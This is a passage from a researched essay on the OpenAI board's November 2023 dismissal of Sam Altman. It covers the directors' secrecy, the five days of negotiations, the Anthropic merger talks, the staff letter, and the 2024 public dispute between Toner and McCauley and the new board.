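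The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defends the directors more strongly in *OpenAI #12*, based on a 2025 account of the firing by Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal*. If her facts are right, he argues, any responsible board would have removed Altman, and the directors erred only in how they did it. He says that either they had a duty to fire Altman or they are lying about what happened. He overlooks the possibility that honest directors relied on a colleague who was mistaken about some of it. Sutskever admits that he treated hearsay about the DSB as knowledge. Even if the rest of their case was sound, giving Altman a hearing and conducting a few interviews would have protected the directors against such errors.

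### Secrecy, speed and the slower routes

The directors kept their plan from Altman because they expected him to stop it. In her podcast interview, quoted in The Verge's *Helen Toner explains why Sam Altman was fired*, Toner said that if he had suspected anything, he would "pull out all the stops" to weaken the directors before they could fire him. Sutskever said under oath that he kept the memo from Altman for the same reason. Their fear was reasonable, because Altman had been trying to remove Toner and one changed vote among the four would have ended the plan.

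The directors also felt unable to reveal how much of their information had come from Murati. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey's account, she said that Altman had responded to her criticism by bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings, until she told him that she would not share her feedback with the board. Protecting a source does not explain why, by the same account, the directors asked Murati herself to become interim chief executive without telling her why they had fired Altman, even though they were counting on her support.

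Secrecy is also the best available explanation for why the directors moved so quickly, since every extra week of meetings increased the chance of a leak. The timing was still poor, because OpenAI's employees were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and a crisis could cost many of them a lot of money. Sutskever had expected the staff not to "feel strongly either way" about the firing. According to Good Morning America, WilmerHale found that the directors had thought the firing would ease the company's management problems and had not expected it to destabilise the company.

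One slower option was to fill the vacant seats first. Sutskever's change of sides had broken the board's deadlock over new directors by giving him and the three independent directors the four votes needed to elect one. They could have done it by written consent without telling Altman. An experienced outsider might have supplied the knowledge of board matters that Sutskever found lacking. But it would have been hard to find one discreetly, because any serious candidate would have asked why four directors were hiding the appointment from the chief executive, and Altman knew many people in the industry.

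An outside inquiry could also have alerted Altman. WilmerHale's investigation took about three months, from December to March, with the new board's open support, and the old directors could not have kept one that size secret. They could have asked a lawyer to do a much smaller one. Three or four confidential interviews, with Kwon and Yoon for instance, would have tested some of the memo's main claims, but any of those people might have told Altman.

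Some claims could have been checked without interviews. The DSB's records could have shown whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through review. Toner had apparently made a similar check before. According to Hagey, Altman had said that the DSB had approved three additions to GPT-4, and Toner found that it had approved only one.

The directors could also have warned Altman. Mentioning the memo's contents might have exposed Murati, but they could have told him, without revealing any source, that his job depended on keeping them informed about product launches and his financial interests. Press accounts of the trial do not describe a formal warning of this sort. Toner said that by November all four had concluded that they could not believe what he told them (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). If so, they would have had little reason to trust a promise to do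 better. This is a good reason for not warning him in November, but a weaker reason for not warning him after the release of ChatGPT a year earlier.

Suspending Altman while lawyers investigated would probably have been the best compromise. The same four directors could have voted to suspend him without warning, so he could not have blocked it beforehand, and he could have answered the charges before they made a final decision. The staff might have rebelled anyway. But the directors could have told them that an inquiry was under way, and would not yet have had to defend a dismissal based on evidence they felt unable to show.

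## What did Toner and McCauley do in the five days after the firing?

Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed Altman's dismissal on Thursday, and it became public on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Wednesday, Altman was coming back, and Toner and McCauley had agreed to leave the board. In between, Toner argued with the executives, told her fellow directors about a possible merger with Anthropic and announced a new chief executive to the staff. McCauley's part is harder to follow because her account comes mostly from a deposition she gave in 2025.

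### An announcement without examples

The directors published their announcement soon after the video call on which Sutskever dismissed Altman. They wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them, that this had hindered their ability to do their job, and that they no longer had confidence in him as leader. They also said that Brockman would step down as chair but stay at the company, but Brockman resigned within hours.

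The board had accused Altman of dishonesty, about as serious an accusation as a board can make, but gave no details that a reader could check. OpenAI declined to answer questions about what he had allegedly concealed (O'Brien, 2023, *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*). Microsoft, which had received little notice, said only that it remained committed to Murati and her team. Two days later, its executives were still discussing the reasons for the firing among themselves. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sent Nadella and others a message on the subject at 7:31 on Sunday morning, according to Internal Tech Emails, which publishes correspondence from court cases.

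OpenAI's staff did not learn much more. Sutskever defended the firing at a company-wide meeting on Friday and denied that it was a hostile takeover. On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees in a memo that "malfeasance" was not the reason for the board's decision. The directors had never alleged any, but their wording had not ruled it out, and the executive now explaining their decision to staff wanted Altman back.

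Altman's side was quicker to tell its story. McCauley testified that she and the other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup," according to The Mendocino Voice. She was not on those calls, so her evidence is second-hand. Brockman was milder in public, writing on Friday night that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened". His post also described who had called whom and when, which was more detail than the directors had given.

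### "Consistent with the mission"

OpenAI's executives wanted reasons too. At one point they threatened to quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a second-hand summary. The directors did not resign.

Toner made her best-known remark of the crisis at a meeting between the board and OpenAI's executives. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever recalled the executives saying that OpenAI would not survive unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied with "something to the effect of that it is consistent", he said, and he thought she had put it "even more directly than that". He did not remember how he had reacted. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but when it came to whether she was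 right in November 2023, his answer was "definitely" no.

In an interview with *The Wall Street Journal* published on 7 December, Toner said that even OpenAI's potential self-destruction might "align with the mission", according to Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*. She described OpenAI as a very unusual organisation whose nonprofit mission "comes first". She also said the directors had fired Altman to strengthen OpenAI, so she was not saying that they wanted the company to collapse.

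OpenAI's charter gives her considerable support. It says OpenAI would "consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others to achieve this outcome", meaning safe and beneficial AGI. It also promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charity's founders plainly did not think its mission required the company to survive whatever happened.

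There is also a practical argument for Toner's position. If directors always had to back down when the company's survival was threatened, executives could reverse any decision by threatening to leave, and the board would have little real power to dismiss a chief executive.

It is much less clear that the company's collapse would have served the mission in November 2023. OpenAI's researchers would have kept working, and by Monday most of them were threatening to do so at Microsoft, where the charity would have had no control over them. Toner may not have known about Microsoft's offer when she spoke, but she could have guessed that the researchers would go elsewhere. To defend the remark as a judgement about OpenAI's actual situation, she would have to show that their work would be safer elsewhere than at OpenAI under Altman. She does not attempt this in her comments to the *Journal*, as Robison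 reports them.

The staff also took the remark very badly. The people in the room had their jobs, several years of work and, for many, most of their wealth tied up in the company. They told others about the remark, and the employees cited it against the board in their letter on Monday.

Toner said that a company lawyer, whom she did not name, put similar pressure on her, warning that the firing might cause OpenAI to collapse and that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign immediately. She called this an "intimidation tactic".

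The lawyer had a point, because directors of a charity must take care of its assets, and the company was by far the most valuable asset this charity controlled. But that did not make immediate resignation Toner's only lawful choice. Her duties were to the nonprofit and its mission, and resigning without settling who would come next might have served both badly. This is Toner's account of the conversation, and the lawyer may have been more tentative than she remembers.

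### The call with Anthropic

On Saturday or Sunday the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, the competitor that Toner's paper had praised. Accounts differ on how the discussion came about.

Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors on a board call about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach. The directors then held a call with Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic. The Anthropic participants expressed excitement about the idea but raised practical difficulties.

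Sutskever was "very unhappy about" the proposed merger. He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive", or at least that none was unsupportive, and he recalled Toner as the most supportive. He could not definitely remember anyone arguing for it. The talks lasted "extremely briefly", and he believed they ended because of practical difficulties, though he did not know what these were. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* suggests these involved both companies' agreements with investors, which is likely enough but only a guess.

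When the transcript became public in the autumn of 2025, Toner replied on X that "this part is false". She wrote that she was not the one who had made the call with Anthropic happen. She also disagreed with Sutskever's recollection that the other directors had supported a merger.

*All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026) reports that the directors discussed both a merger and making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI, and that Toner testified she thought it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

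The two accounts are closer than Toner's post makes them look. If she said on a board call that a merger was worth considering, she could easily have seemed supportive to a colleague who firmly opposed it, even if she was undecided. Her post, as the institute quotes it, also does not address Sutskever's statement that she was the one who told the board about the proposal. The accounts do directly conflict about McCauley and D'Angelo. Sutskever considered both more supportive than he was, while Toner said that neither supported a merger.

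It is still unclear who made the first approach. Palazzolo reported at the time, in The Information's *Anthropic Goes It Alone*, that OpenAI's board had approached Dario Amodei. That fits Toner's denial if another director or an intermediary contacted him. According to other press reports, Amodei turned the board down. An account from Anthropic might settle the matter, but the company does not appear to have published one.

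Drew pointed out in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that a merger could have put Amodei in charge of OpenAI. Amodei and his sister, Daniela, had left senior jobs there in 2020. Altman's supporters understandably found the merger talks suspicious, since they came a few weeks after Toner's paper. Before asking Sutskever about the talks, OpenAI's lawyer had him confirm that Karnofsky, Toner's predecessor on the board, was married to Daniela Amodei.

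But the talks look improvised. If Toner had helped to fire Altman to hand the company to Anthropic, she would presumably have checked beforehand whether Anthropic could take it. The directors seem to have realized over the weekend that they had no one to run OpenAI, and to have considered the head of a company with similar aims. Some of them may have thought a merger was in the spirit of the charter's promise to assist a safety-conscious competitor, although nobody claimed that Anthropic was about to build AGI.

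### From Murati to Shear

The directors had planned for Murati to run the company while they looked for a permanent chief executive, but she did not defend their decision to the staff. Toner testified, as Field reported, that Murati told the board she did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the firing. Toner said Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realise "that she was the wind". Toner thought Murati could legitimize the firing herself, because employees trusted her and her own complaints had helped to persuade the directors.

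Toner also called her "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive". This is arguably a little unfair, because the directors needed her to vouch for a decision they had not explained to her beforehand, and she was waiting for them to make their case.

On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. Murati, Lightcap and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, pressed for a new board. The directors were apparently more willing to compromise than their public statements suggested. The Verge had reported on Saturday that they had agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return. Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration", and later complained that the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". The texts Field quotes do not show whether Toner or McCauley had said they wanted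 him back.

Murati had used her position to rehire Altman, and she told him that D'Angelo knew. This was probably one reason the directors wanted to replace her that night. Nat Friedman, former head of the software site GitHub, and Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, had reportedly turned the job down. Emmett Shear, a co-founder and former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch, accepted it.

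Murati and Altman exchanged 78 texts between early Sunday evening and Monday morning. When he asked whether things were going well or badly, she answered, "Directionally very bad." The directors would not let him join their meeting, and they wanted a new chief executive in place that night, whom she called "rando twitch guy". Altman offered to "just walk away" if that would help. Murati told him that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and only wanted to keep his "hand" off AGI. This is her summary, and she was trying to bring Altman back when she wrote it, but it suggests that she had understood the directors much as the executives had understood Toner.

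Toner told the staff about Shear in a Slack message to everyone in the channel, which OpenAI's lawyers later marked as exhibit DX 1049 in *Musk v. Altman*. The message is usually timed at 1:42 a.m. UTC on 20 November, which was 5:42 p.m. on Sunday in California. That is probably too early, because Murati's phone records show her still telling Altman at about 2:30 a.m. that the directors wanted to appoint Shear, which was later than 1:42 even if her records are also in UTC.

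The board also issued a statement on Sunday, saying that it stood firmly by the firing, which it called "the only path" to defending OpenAI's mission. The directors added that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Murati texted Nadella that she was not signing the statement.

After two days of demands for specifics, the directors repeated Friday's accusation in stronger language. Dozens of employees announced their resignations in response to Shear's appointment. Shear soon promised an investigation into how the board had removed Altman.

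### The letter and Microsoft's offer

Microsoft responded the same night, and by Monday morning Altman and Brockman were working for the company (Meyer, 2023, *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*). Nadella later told the jury that he had been worried they would start a competitor and wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology". He also offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff.

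This made it much easier for employees to threaten to leave, which they did on Monday in a letter to the board. They called on all the directors to resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman, and said Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. "You have never provided any written evidence," they wrote, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*. They also complained that the board had replaced Murati within two days, against the company's interests.

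Murati's name came first on the letter. Accounts differ on how many employees signed because the number grew quickly. An early PYMNTS report gave more than 500 out of 770. A widely cited later count was 745, about 97% of staff, and Field puts the eventual figure at more than 750.

It is hard to know how many of them would have gone to Microsoft. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reports Lightcap's estimate that paying employees for their OpenAI shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's. Microsoft might have balked at that. But the threat could work without all the employees leaving, and the directors had no good way to find out who was bluffing.

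Sutskever also signed, and wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions and had never intended to harm OpenAI. Asked under oath why he had stopped supporting the firing, he said, "Because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed." He had accepted the executives' prediction, as Toner apparently had for the sake of argument, but he drew the opposite conclusion from it.

With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, and under the 2016 bylaws three of them could decide most matters. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo therefore still had a majority without Sutskever. If D'Angelo had joined Sutskever in wanting Altman back, the vote would have been two against two, so the executives needed Toner or McCauley to agree to any settlement. Early on Monday, Murati texted Kevin Scott that they were "close to having the board resign", and he asked, "For real this time?", but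 a settlement took nearly two more days.

### The terms of Altman's return

Late on Tuesday 21 November, California time, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return as chief executive under a new initial board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo.

| Director | Before the firing | After the firing | After the settlement |
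|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | On the board | Off | Off |
| Greg Brockman | Chair | Off | Off |
| Ilya Sutskever | On the board | On the board | Off |
| Helen Toner | On the board | On the board | Off |
| Tasha McCauley | On the board | On the board | Off |
| Adam D'Angelo | On the board | On the board | On the board |
| Bret Taylor | – | – | Chair |
| Lawrence Summers | – | – | On the board |

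Altman had repeatedly insisted that everyone who voted for his removal should resign, but D'Angelo stayed. Altman and Brockman gave up their claims to board seats for the time being, and Altman accepted an investigation of his conduct. In a message that OpenAI published on his return, he said that Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo would expand the board, improve the company's governance and oversee "an independent review of recent events".

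These were real concessions, given how weak the directors' position had become. Toner and McCauley gave up their seats, but one colleague who knew why they had acted stayed on the board, and Altman could not vote on who would investigate him. How much this mattered depended on the new directors. Altman was back on the board by March 2024, after WilmerHale had finished its review.

McCauley was concerned from the start that Taylor could not make disinterested decisions about Altman. She testified that Altman had proposed Taylor as a director earlier in 2023, when the old board was trying to fill its empty seats. She recalled that D'Angelo interviewed Taylor at that time, and that Taylor said he had known Altman for a very long time and had many connections to him.

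McCauley said she was not sure she remembered this exactly, and she seems to have heard it from D'Angelo. If Taylor did raise the problem himself, that would also reflect well on him. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever, who said he had no reason to doubt the independence of either Taylor or Summers. But if McCauley already had these concerns in November 2023, she accepted a chair she did not fully trust, presumably because the alternative was to oversee a company with no staff.

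Toner posted that she had "enormous respect for the OpenAI team", wished them and the new board well, and said she would continue her work on AI policy, safety and security. Robison noted that she did not mention Altman. In another post, Toner wrote that the decision had been about the board's ability to supervise the company, and that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". The coverage records little, if any, public reaction from McCauley.

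### Why did they not explain themselves?

From Friday's announcement to Toner's posts, the directors consistently said that Altman had made it impossible for them to supervise him properly. Their consistency counts in their favour, because people who invent a reason afterwards tend to change it. But they never gave the public an example, even though the people whose support they needed were asking for examples from the first day. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported that Murati later testified that the process "wasn't transparent" and said OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

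On Sunday night Murati told Altman that the directors had gone through all their reasons with her and explained "why you can't be ceo". On Monday the employees complained specifically that they had seen no written evidence, so the directors may have given some explanations aloud. If so, they gave them too late and to too few people.

Their best reason for holding back was that they needed to protect Murati as a source. She was working to bring Altman back and had not agreed to be named, so they could hardly publish her screenshots.

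The directors probably also had legal reasons to say little. Companies tend to give few details when they dismiss a senior executive, since any specific accusation of dishonesty can lead to a defamation claim. A company lawyer had already told Toner that she risked breaching her duties, and Altman wondered in a text to Murati whether the directors were "ramped up for crazy lawsuits" against him. With both the directors and Altman thinking about court, a lawyer would have advised the directors to write down as little as possible. A public list of Altman's alleged lies would also have made it harder to reach an agreement while the two sides were negotiating over his return.

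The directors could still have given some explanation. In her deposition, McCauley agreed that six incidents had contributed to the firing, and only one of them, about the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, clearly depended on screenshots. The directors knew firsthand that Altman had not told them before releasing ChatGPT. They could have told the staff this on Friday afternoon without exposing Murati, and with little legal risk if it was true. Employees might well have thought it a poor reason to fire a successful chief executive, but they would have had something to argue about besides the directors' motives.

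The directors may have feared that reaction, since their case was about a pattern and any single incident would have sounded minor. Or they may have assumed that people would accept the board's word, as Sutskever did when he expected the staff not to mind much. In her December interview with the *Journal*, nearly three weeks after the firing, Toner no longer had a board seat to protect. She said that the issue had been trust rather than AI safety, but still declined to discuss what Altman had done.

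## How did they explain themselves in public in 2024?

Toner and McCauley gave the public no examples of Altman's alleged dishonesty under their own names until May 2024, six months after they fired him. That month they published a joint essay in The Economist about why OpenAI's structure had failed, and Toner described some of the directors' complaints on the podcast The TED AI Show. OpenAI's new board responded to both within days.

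### Six months with few details

In the meantime Toner gave one interview, her first, to *The Wall Street Journal* in December 2023, but she offered no details of what Altman had done. The article cited unnamed people who said he had left one director with the misleading impression that another wanted Toner gone, a charge Toner later made herself. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, a claim-by-claim review on an online forum, quotes the passage.

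The day after that interview came out, OpenAI's new board hired WilmerHale to investigate the firing. Toner and McCauley were both witnesses, so they had good reason to stay quiet. A witness who argues her case in the newspapers can seem to be trying to influence the result. The podcast's host, Bilawal Sidhu, told listeners that Toner "was advised to keep mum" during the investigation. He did not say who had advised her, and she did not discuss it in the interview.

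The investigation explains only part of the delay, because it ended on 8 March 2024 and Toner and McCauley waited another eleven weeks to publish their essay. Altman rejoined the board on the day the investigation ended, and Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI also appointed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo as new directors.

By then OpenAI was in the news for other reasons. Sutskever announced his resignation on 15 May. Jan Leike also left. He had jointly led the team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team. Vox reported that departing employees risked losing their vested shares if they criticised the company. According to Hetzner, Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that he had not known about the clause allowing this, and that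 he was embarrassed by it.

This news made the former directors' warnings more topical and gave readers a reason not to treat former employees' silence as approval of Altman. But it may not be why Toner talked. When the podcast came out on 28 May, she posted that she had recorded it a few weeks earlier, so she probably agreed to the interview before most of these stories appeared.

### The argument in The Economist

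The Economist published Toner and McCauley's essay on Sunday 26 May. They wrote that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely and ethically, "it would have been OpenAI". A charity controlled the company, investors had agreed to put its mission before their profits, and the directors had the power to dismiss the chief executive. They described the board's duty as providing independent oversight and protecting the company's "public-interest mission".

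They gave two reasons why this had not worked. The first was that Altman's long-standing "patterns of behavior" had undermined the board's oversight of important decisions and internal safety procedures. The essay also described a "toxic culture of lying", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*. The second reason was that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

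Toner and McCauley stood by the firing, which they presented as an attempt to save OpenAI's structure. According to Kachwala (2024), in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, they said that Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety-focused staff boded ill for the company's experiment in governing itself.

They also objected that OpenAI had given few specifics to justify the WilmerHale review's conclusion and had not released the report to employees, the press or the public. The forum reviewer found this somewhat ironic, since people had criticised the old board for much the same thing. The old directors' failure to explain themselves damaged them badly, but their complaint is still reasonable, because that failure did not give the new directors a reason to do the same.

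Toner and McCauley concluded that governments must regulate AI companies because the companies need outsiders to hold them accountable, according to Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024). Toner explained the kind of regulation she had in mind in a podcast interview, *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (The TED AI Show, 2024).

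Her proposals were fairly modest. She said that many existing laws already cover AI, such as those against discrimination in lending, and that the agencies enforcing them mostly need more staff or small changes to their powers. She thought the most advanced systems might need new rules. She most liked policies that would help governments understand the technology, such as President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies training especially advanced systems to report certain information about them. She pointed out that the order did not require the government to approve a model. She also wanted more public money for the science of measuring what AI systems can do.

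This fits her experience on the board. She had complained that the directors could not find out how well OpenAI's safety processes were working, and she now wanted governments to have a right to information. Sidhu said afterwards that he had expected her to want as many laws as possible, but that she was not like that at all.

### Does one failure show that AI companies cannot govern themselves?

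Toner and McCauley argue that OpenAI had the strongest protections of any AI company, that these failed under commercial pressure, and that weaker protections at other companies would therefore fail too. The argument holds only if OpenAI's protections were the strongest and commercial pressure was what defeated the board, and both claims are open to doubt.

OpenAI's formal protections were unusually strong, but its board had only six members, half of them executives. Fortune (2023) described the board as fairly small and inexperienced. The independent directors relied on Altman for most of what they knew about the company. They could dismiss him but could not stop his staff from following him or Microsoft from hiring them.

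Another company could keep a charity in control and fix at least some of this. It could give the directors their own staff and lawyers, let employees report problems to them directly, and make its investors promise not to hire its workforce during a dispute. Caputo (2024) similarly argues in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that teams working for the public good inside AI companies will be largely ineffective unless they are independent. By that standard, OpenAI's board was only partly independent, because three of its members did not work for the company but could learn little about it without employees' help.

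It is also hard to say what defeated the board, because the two reasons in the essay lead to different conclusions. If the trouble was mainly Altman's dishonesty, the same structure might have worked under a more candid chief executive, and its failure reflects more on him than on self-governance. Toner and McCauley could fairly reply that a board has to be able to deal with a dishonest chief executive, since an honest one needs much less supervision. But the directors also made mistakes, above all by accusing Altman without giving his employees a single example, and one case cannot show whether a better prepared board would have won.

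There is decent evidence that money mattered. Toner said on the podcast that some employees wanted Altman back because they were about to make a lot of money from a sale of shares. The governance experts who spoke to Fortune during the crisis disagreed about whether OpenAI's model could ever have worked. One of them, Jason Schloetzer of Georgetown University, thought the nonprofit structure had been sensible but that the pressure to make money from the technology was perhaps "just too great". Toner and McCauley wrote something similar six months later.

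The word "reliably" is important in their essay because a single failure cannot show that self-governance always fails, only that it can fail, even at a company whose founders had taken more trouble over it than most. If the risks of advanced AI are as serious as OpenAI itself maintained, this is a good reason to want a second safeguard outside the company.

A government regulator would keep its authority when a company's staff threaten to resign, an advantage that is hard to give any board. But it would have even less direct access to information about the company. Toner acknowledged this on the podcast, saying that a typical Senate staffer might cover technology along with trade, veterans' affairs, agriculture and education. If directors entitled to question the chief executive could not get accurate answers, officials who only receive reports from a company may not do better, unless they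 can also inspect its records and punish false statements.

The case for regulation is therefore better supported than the claim that AI companies cannot govern themselves, and it does not depend on that claim, because regulation would be worth having even if most boards did their job. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, had made a different argument for public control soon after the firing. In GZERO Media's *Like asking the butcher how to test his meat*, she said the affair showed that companies alone were not the "legitimate or most fit" party to govern powerful AI. Her argument about legitimacy did not depend on whether Toner and McCauley won.

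### What Toner said on The TED AI Show

Most of the podcast was about AI policy, but Toner began with the firing. She said that for years Altman had made the board's job very difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board". She said she could not share all the examples, and gave these:

| Charge | Details Toner gave | Details she left out |
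|---|---|---|
| Altman did not tell the board before releasing ChatGPT | November 2022; the directors found out on Twitter | Whether the board had asked to hear about launches |
| He did not tell the board that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund | He "constantly" presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company | When and to whom he had said so |
| He gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes | It happened "on multiple occasions" | Which processes, and what he said about them |
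| He lied to other directors to get her off the board | Late October 2023, after her paper came out | What he said, and to which directors |
| Two executives said they could not trust him | Mostly October 2023; they sent screenshots and other documents | Their names and what the documents showed |

This was much more than the directors had said in November, but outsiders could still check very little of it. Only the first two charges concerned a specific fact that someone could confirm or deny, and in those Toner complained mainly that Altman had kept quiet, not that he had lied in the ordinary sense. She used the word "lying" about the attempt to remove her and about what the executives' screenshots showed, but she gave no quotation or document for either.

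Toner argued that the pattern mattered more than the separate incidents. She said that Altman could always give an innocent-sounding explanation for any one of them, and that the directors had been trying to improve the board's procedures before they gave up on him. This is a fair description of how people lose trust in a colleague, but such a pattern is difficult to prove to strangers, who see a short list of incidents and can find an innocent explanation for each.

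Toner said the two executives had used the phrase "psychological abuse", had told the directors that Altman was not the right person to lead the company to AGI, and did not believe he would change. She added that they had "since tried to kind of minimize what they told us".

Toner did not name them, but Murati and Sutskever had both distanced themselves from the firing through their lawyers that March, when *The New York Times* wrote about their part in it. Murati's lawyer called it "flat wrong" that she had approached the board to get Altman fired or supported its actions. Sutskever's lawyer called claims that he had approached the board "categorically false". Sutskever's later testimony about the memo he sent the directors supports Toner's remark, at least in his case.

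Sidhu also asked why there had been so much pressure to bring Altman back. Toner said employees had heard that either Altman would return at once, with no accountability and a board of his choosing, or OpenAI would be destroyed. She pointed out that the eventual settlement was neither. She also said that people were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics, and that some who'd had terrible experiences with him did not dare say so in case he returned.

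Both explanations are plausible, but they leave out the employees' own role. The forum reviewer noted that the threat to OpenAI came largely from the employees who had promised to leave. Fear can explain why some of Altman's critics kept quiet or signed the letter, but Toner gave no indication of how many such critics there were. She also did not mention that the directors had told the staff little, which must have made it easier for others to define the choice the staff faced.

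Finally, Toner said that Altman had similar trouble in earlier jobs. She said Y Combinator had fired him, and that managers at Loopt, his first start-up, had twice asked its board to fire him. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, denied that it had fired Altman, saying it had only asked him to choose between running it and running OpenAI. Toner's claim was a poor choice for an interview about honesty, because Graham had already told the *Journal* in December that "fired" was the wrong word. It made her somewhat less credible to the forum reviewer, who complained that she had no "smoking gun" and came away thinking slightly better of Altman.

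Toner only partly explained why the directors had not spoken earlier. Her fear that Altman would block the firing explains the secrecy beforehand, but not why the directors said so little afterwards, when he already knew. Her account makes their silence a little harder to understand, because they had discussed firing him for several weeks and had lawyers who could have helped prepare a statement.

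### OpenAI's replies

The makers of The TED AI Show sent Altman a transcript before they released the episode and invited him to respond. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, replied, and Sidhu read his reply in full at the end of the episode. Taylor said the board was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues". He said that a committee of the board had worked with WilmerHale on an extensive review, which had concluded that the old board did not fire Altman because of worries about how safe or secure OpenAI's products were, how fast it was developing them, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, business partners and customers. He added that over 95% of employees, including senior leaders, had asked for Altman's reinstatement and the old board's resignation. He said OpenAI remained focused on moving forward and on its mission to ensure that AGI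 benefits all of humanity.

Altman responded the next day in an interview. "I respectfully, but very significantly disagree with her recollection of events," he said. He said that OpenAI had thought of ChatGPT as a low-key research release and had not expected what happened. He added that the underlying model had been available for about eight months and that he had talked to the board about the company's plans for releasing models. He did not deny that the directors had learned of the launch itself from Twitter.

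Taylor and his fellow director Lawrence Summers then wrote their own article for The Economist, published on 30 May. They said they did not accept Toner and McCauley's claims about events at OpenAI. They wrote that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve, and that their first step had been to commission an outside review by WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. Toner and McCauley had given the review "ample input", which Taylor and Summers said they had considered carefully.

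Taylor and Summers said the review had rejected the idea that any safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. They said that in six months of almost daily contact with the company, they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" and consistently collegial with his managers. They repeated OpenAI's point that ChatGPT had been a research project built on an existing model, and regretted that Toner kept returning to matters the review had examined. But they agreed with Toner and McCauley that AI needs effective regulation, and said OpenAI had discussed AI with government officials. Two days earlier, the company had announced a safety and security committee led by board members.

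The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, accused Taylor and Summers of attacking a straw man. He pointed out that the old board had fired Altman over his lack of candour, and that Taylor and Summers had responded by denying that it fired him over safety. He noted that their article never used the word "candor" and discussed the trustworthiness only of software. The article also left out WilmerHale's finding that trust between the old board and Altman had broken down, although OpenAI had published it on its own website.

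Marcus is right that the new board did not address the central charge, but he is a little harsh in calling the safety argument an invention. Toner and McCauley had written in their essay about safety procedures and the departure of safety staff. A reader could easily have concluded that safety was behind the firing, and the new board was entitled to correct that impression.

Its praise of Altman is weaker, because his openness with the new directors does not show that he had been open with the old ones, especially since he had just lost his job over this issue and was under investigation for part of that time. The documents and interviews, which most readers could not see, gave Taylor and Summers much better grounds for confidence. Taylor and Summers could have used this evidence to say whether Altman had told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner to leave, but neither reply mentions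 it.

### Honesty or safety?

Toner and McCauley's explanation changed less than the argument with Taylor and Summers suggests. In 2023 the directors had spoken of oversight and trust. In 2024 Toner and McCauley returned to oversight in their essay, and Toner said on the podcast that the directors could no longer believe what Altman told them. The headline of her *Financial Times* interview in August 2024 quoted her as saying, "It was about trust and accountability."

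Safety became more prominent in the directors' explanations in May 2024. Toner had said in December 2023 that the firing was not about AI safety, but in May one of her main examples concerned safety processes, and the essay counted the loss of safety staff among the bad signs at OpenAI. These statements are compatible. If a chief executive tells the board that a model has passed a safety review when it has not, the directors may fire him for misleading them even if the model turns out to be harmless. Information about safety was also among the things this board most needed to do its job.

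But the change of emphasis suited their purpose. Chief executives in every industry sometimes mislead their boards, so Toner and McCauley needed the dangers of AI, not just a dispute about Altman's honesty, to make a case for new laws. Emphasizing those dangers made the essay more relevant to policymakers, but it also let Taylor and Summers reply about safety without addressing Altman's honesty.

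The accusation also became harsher, going from "not consistently candid," which can describe someone who leaves things out, to "outright lying." Toner may have thought in November that the milder phrase was legally safer, or that readers would understand it as a polite way of calling Altman a liar. Either way, the harsher accusation required stronger evidence, and she offered only a little more.

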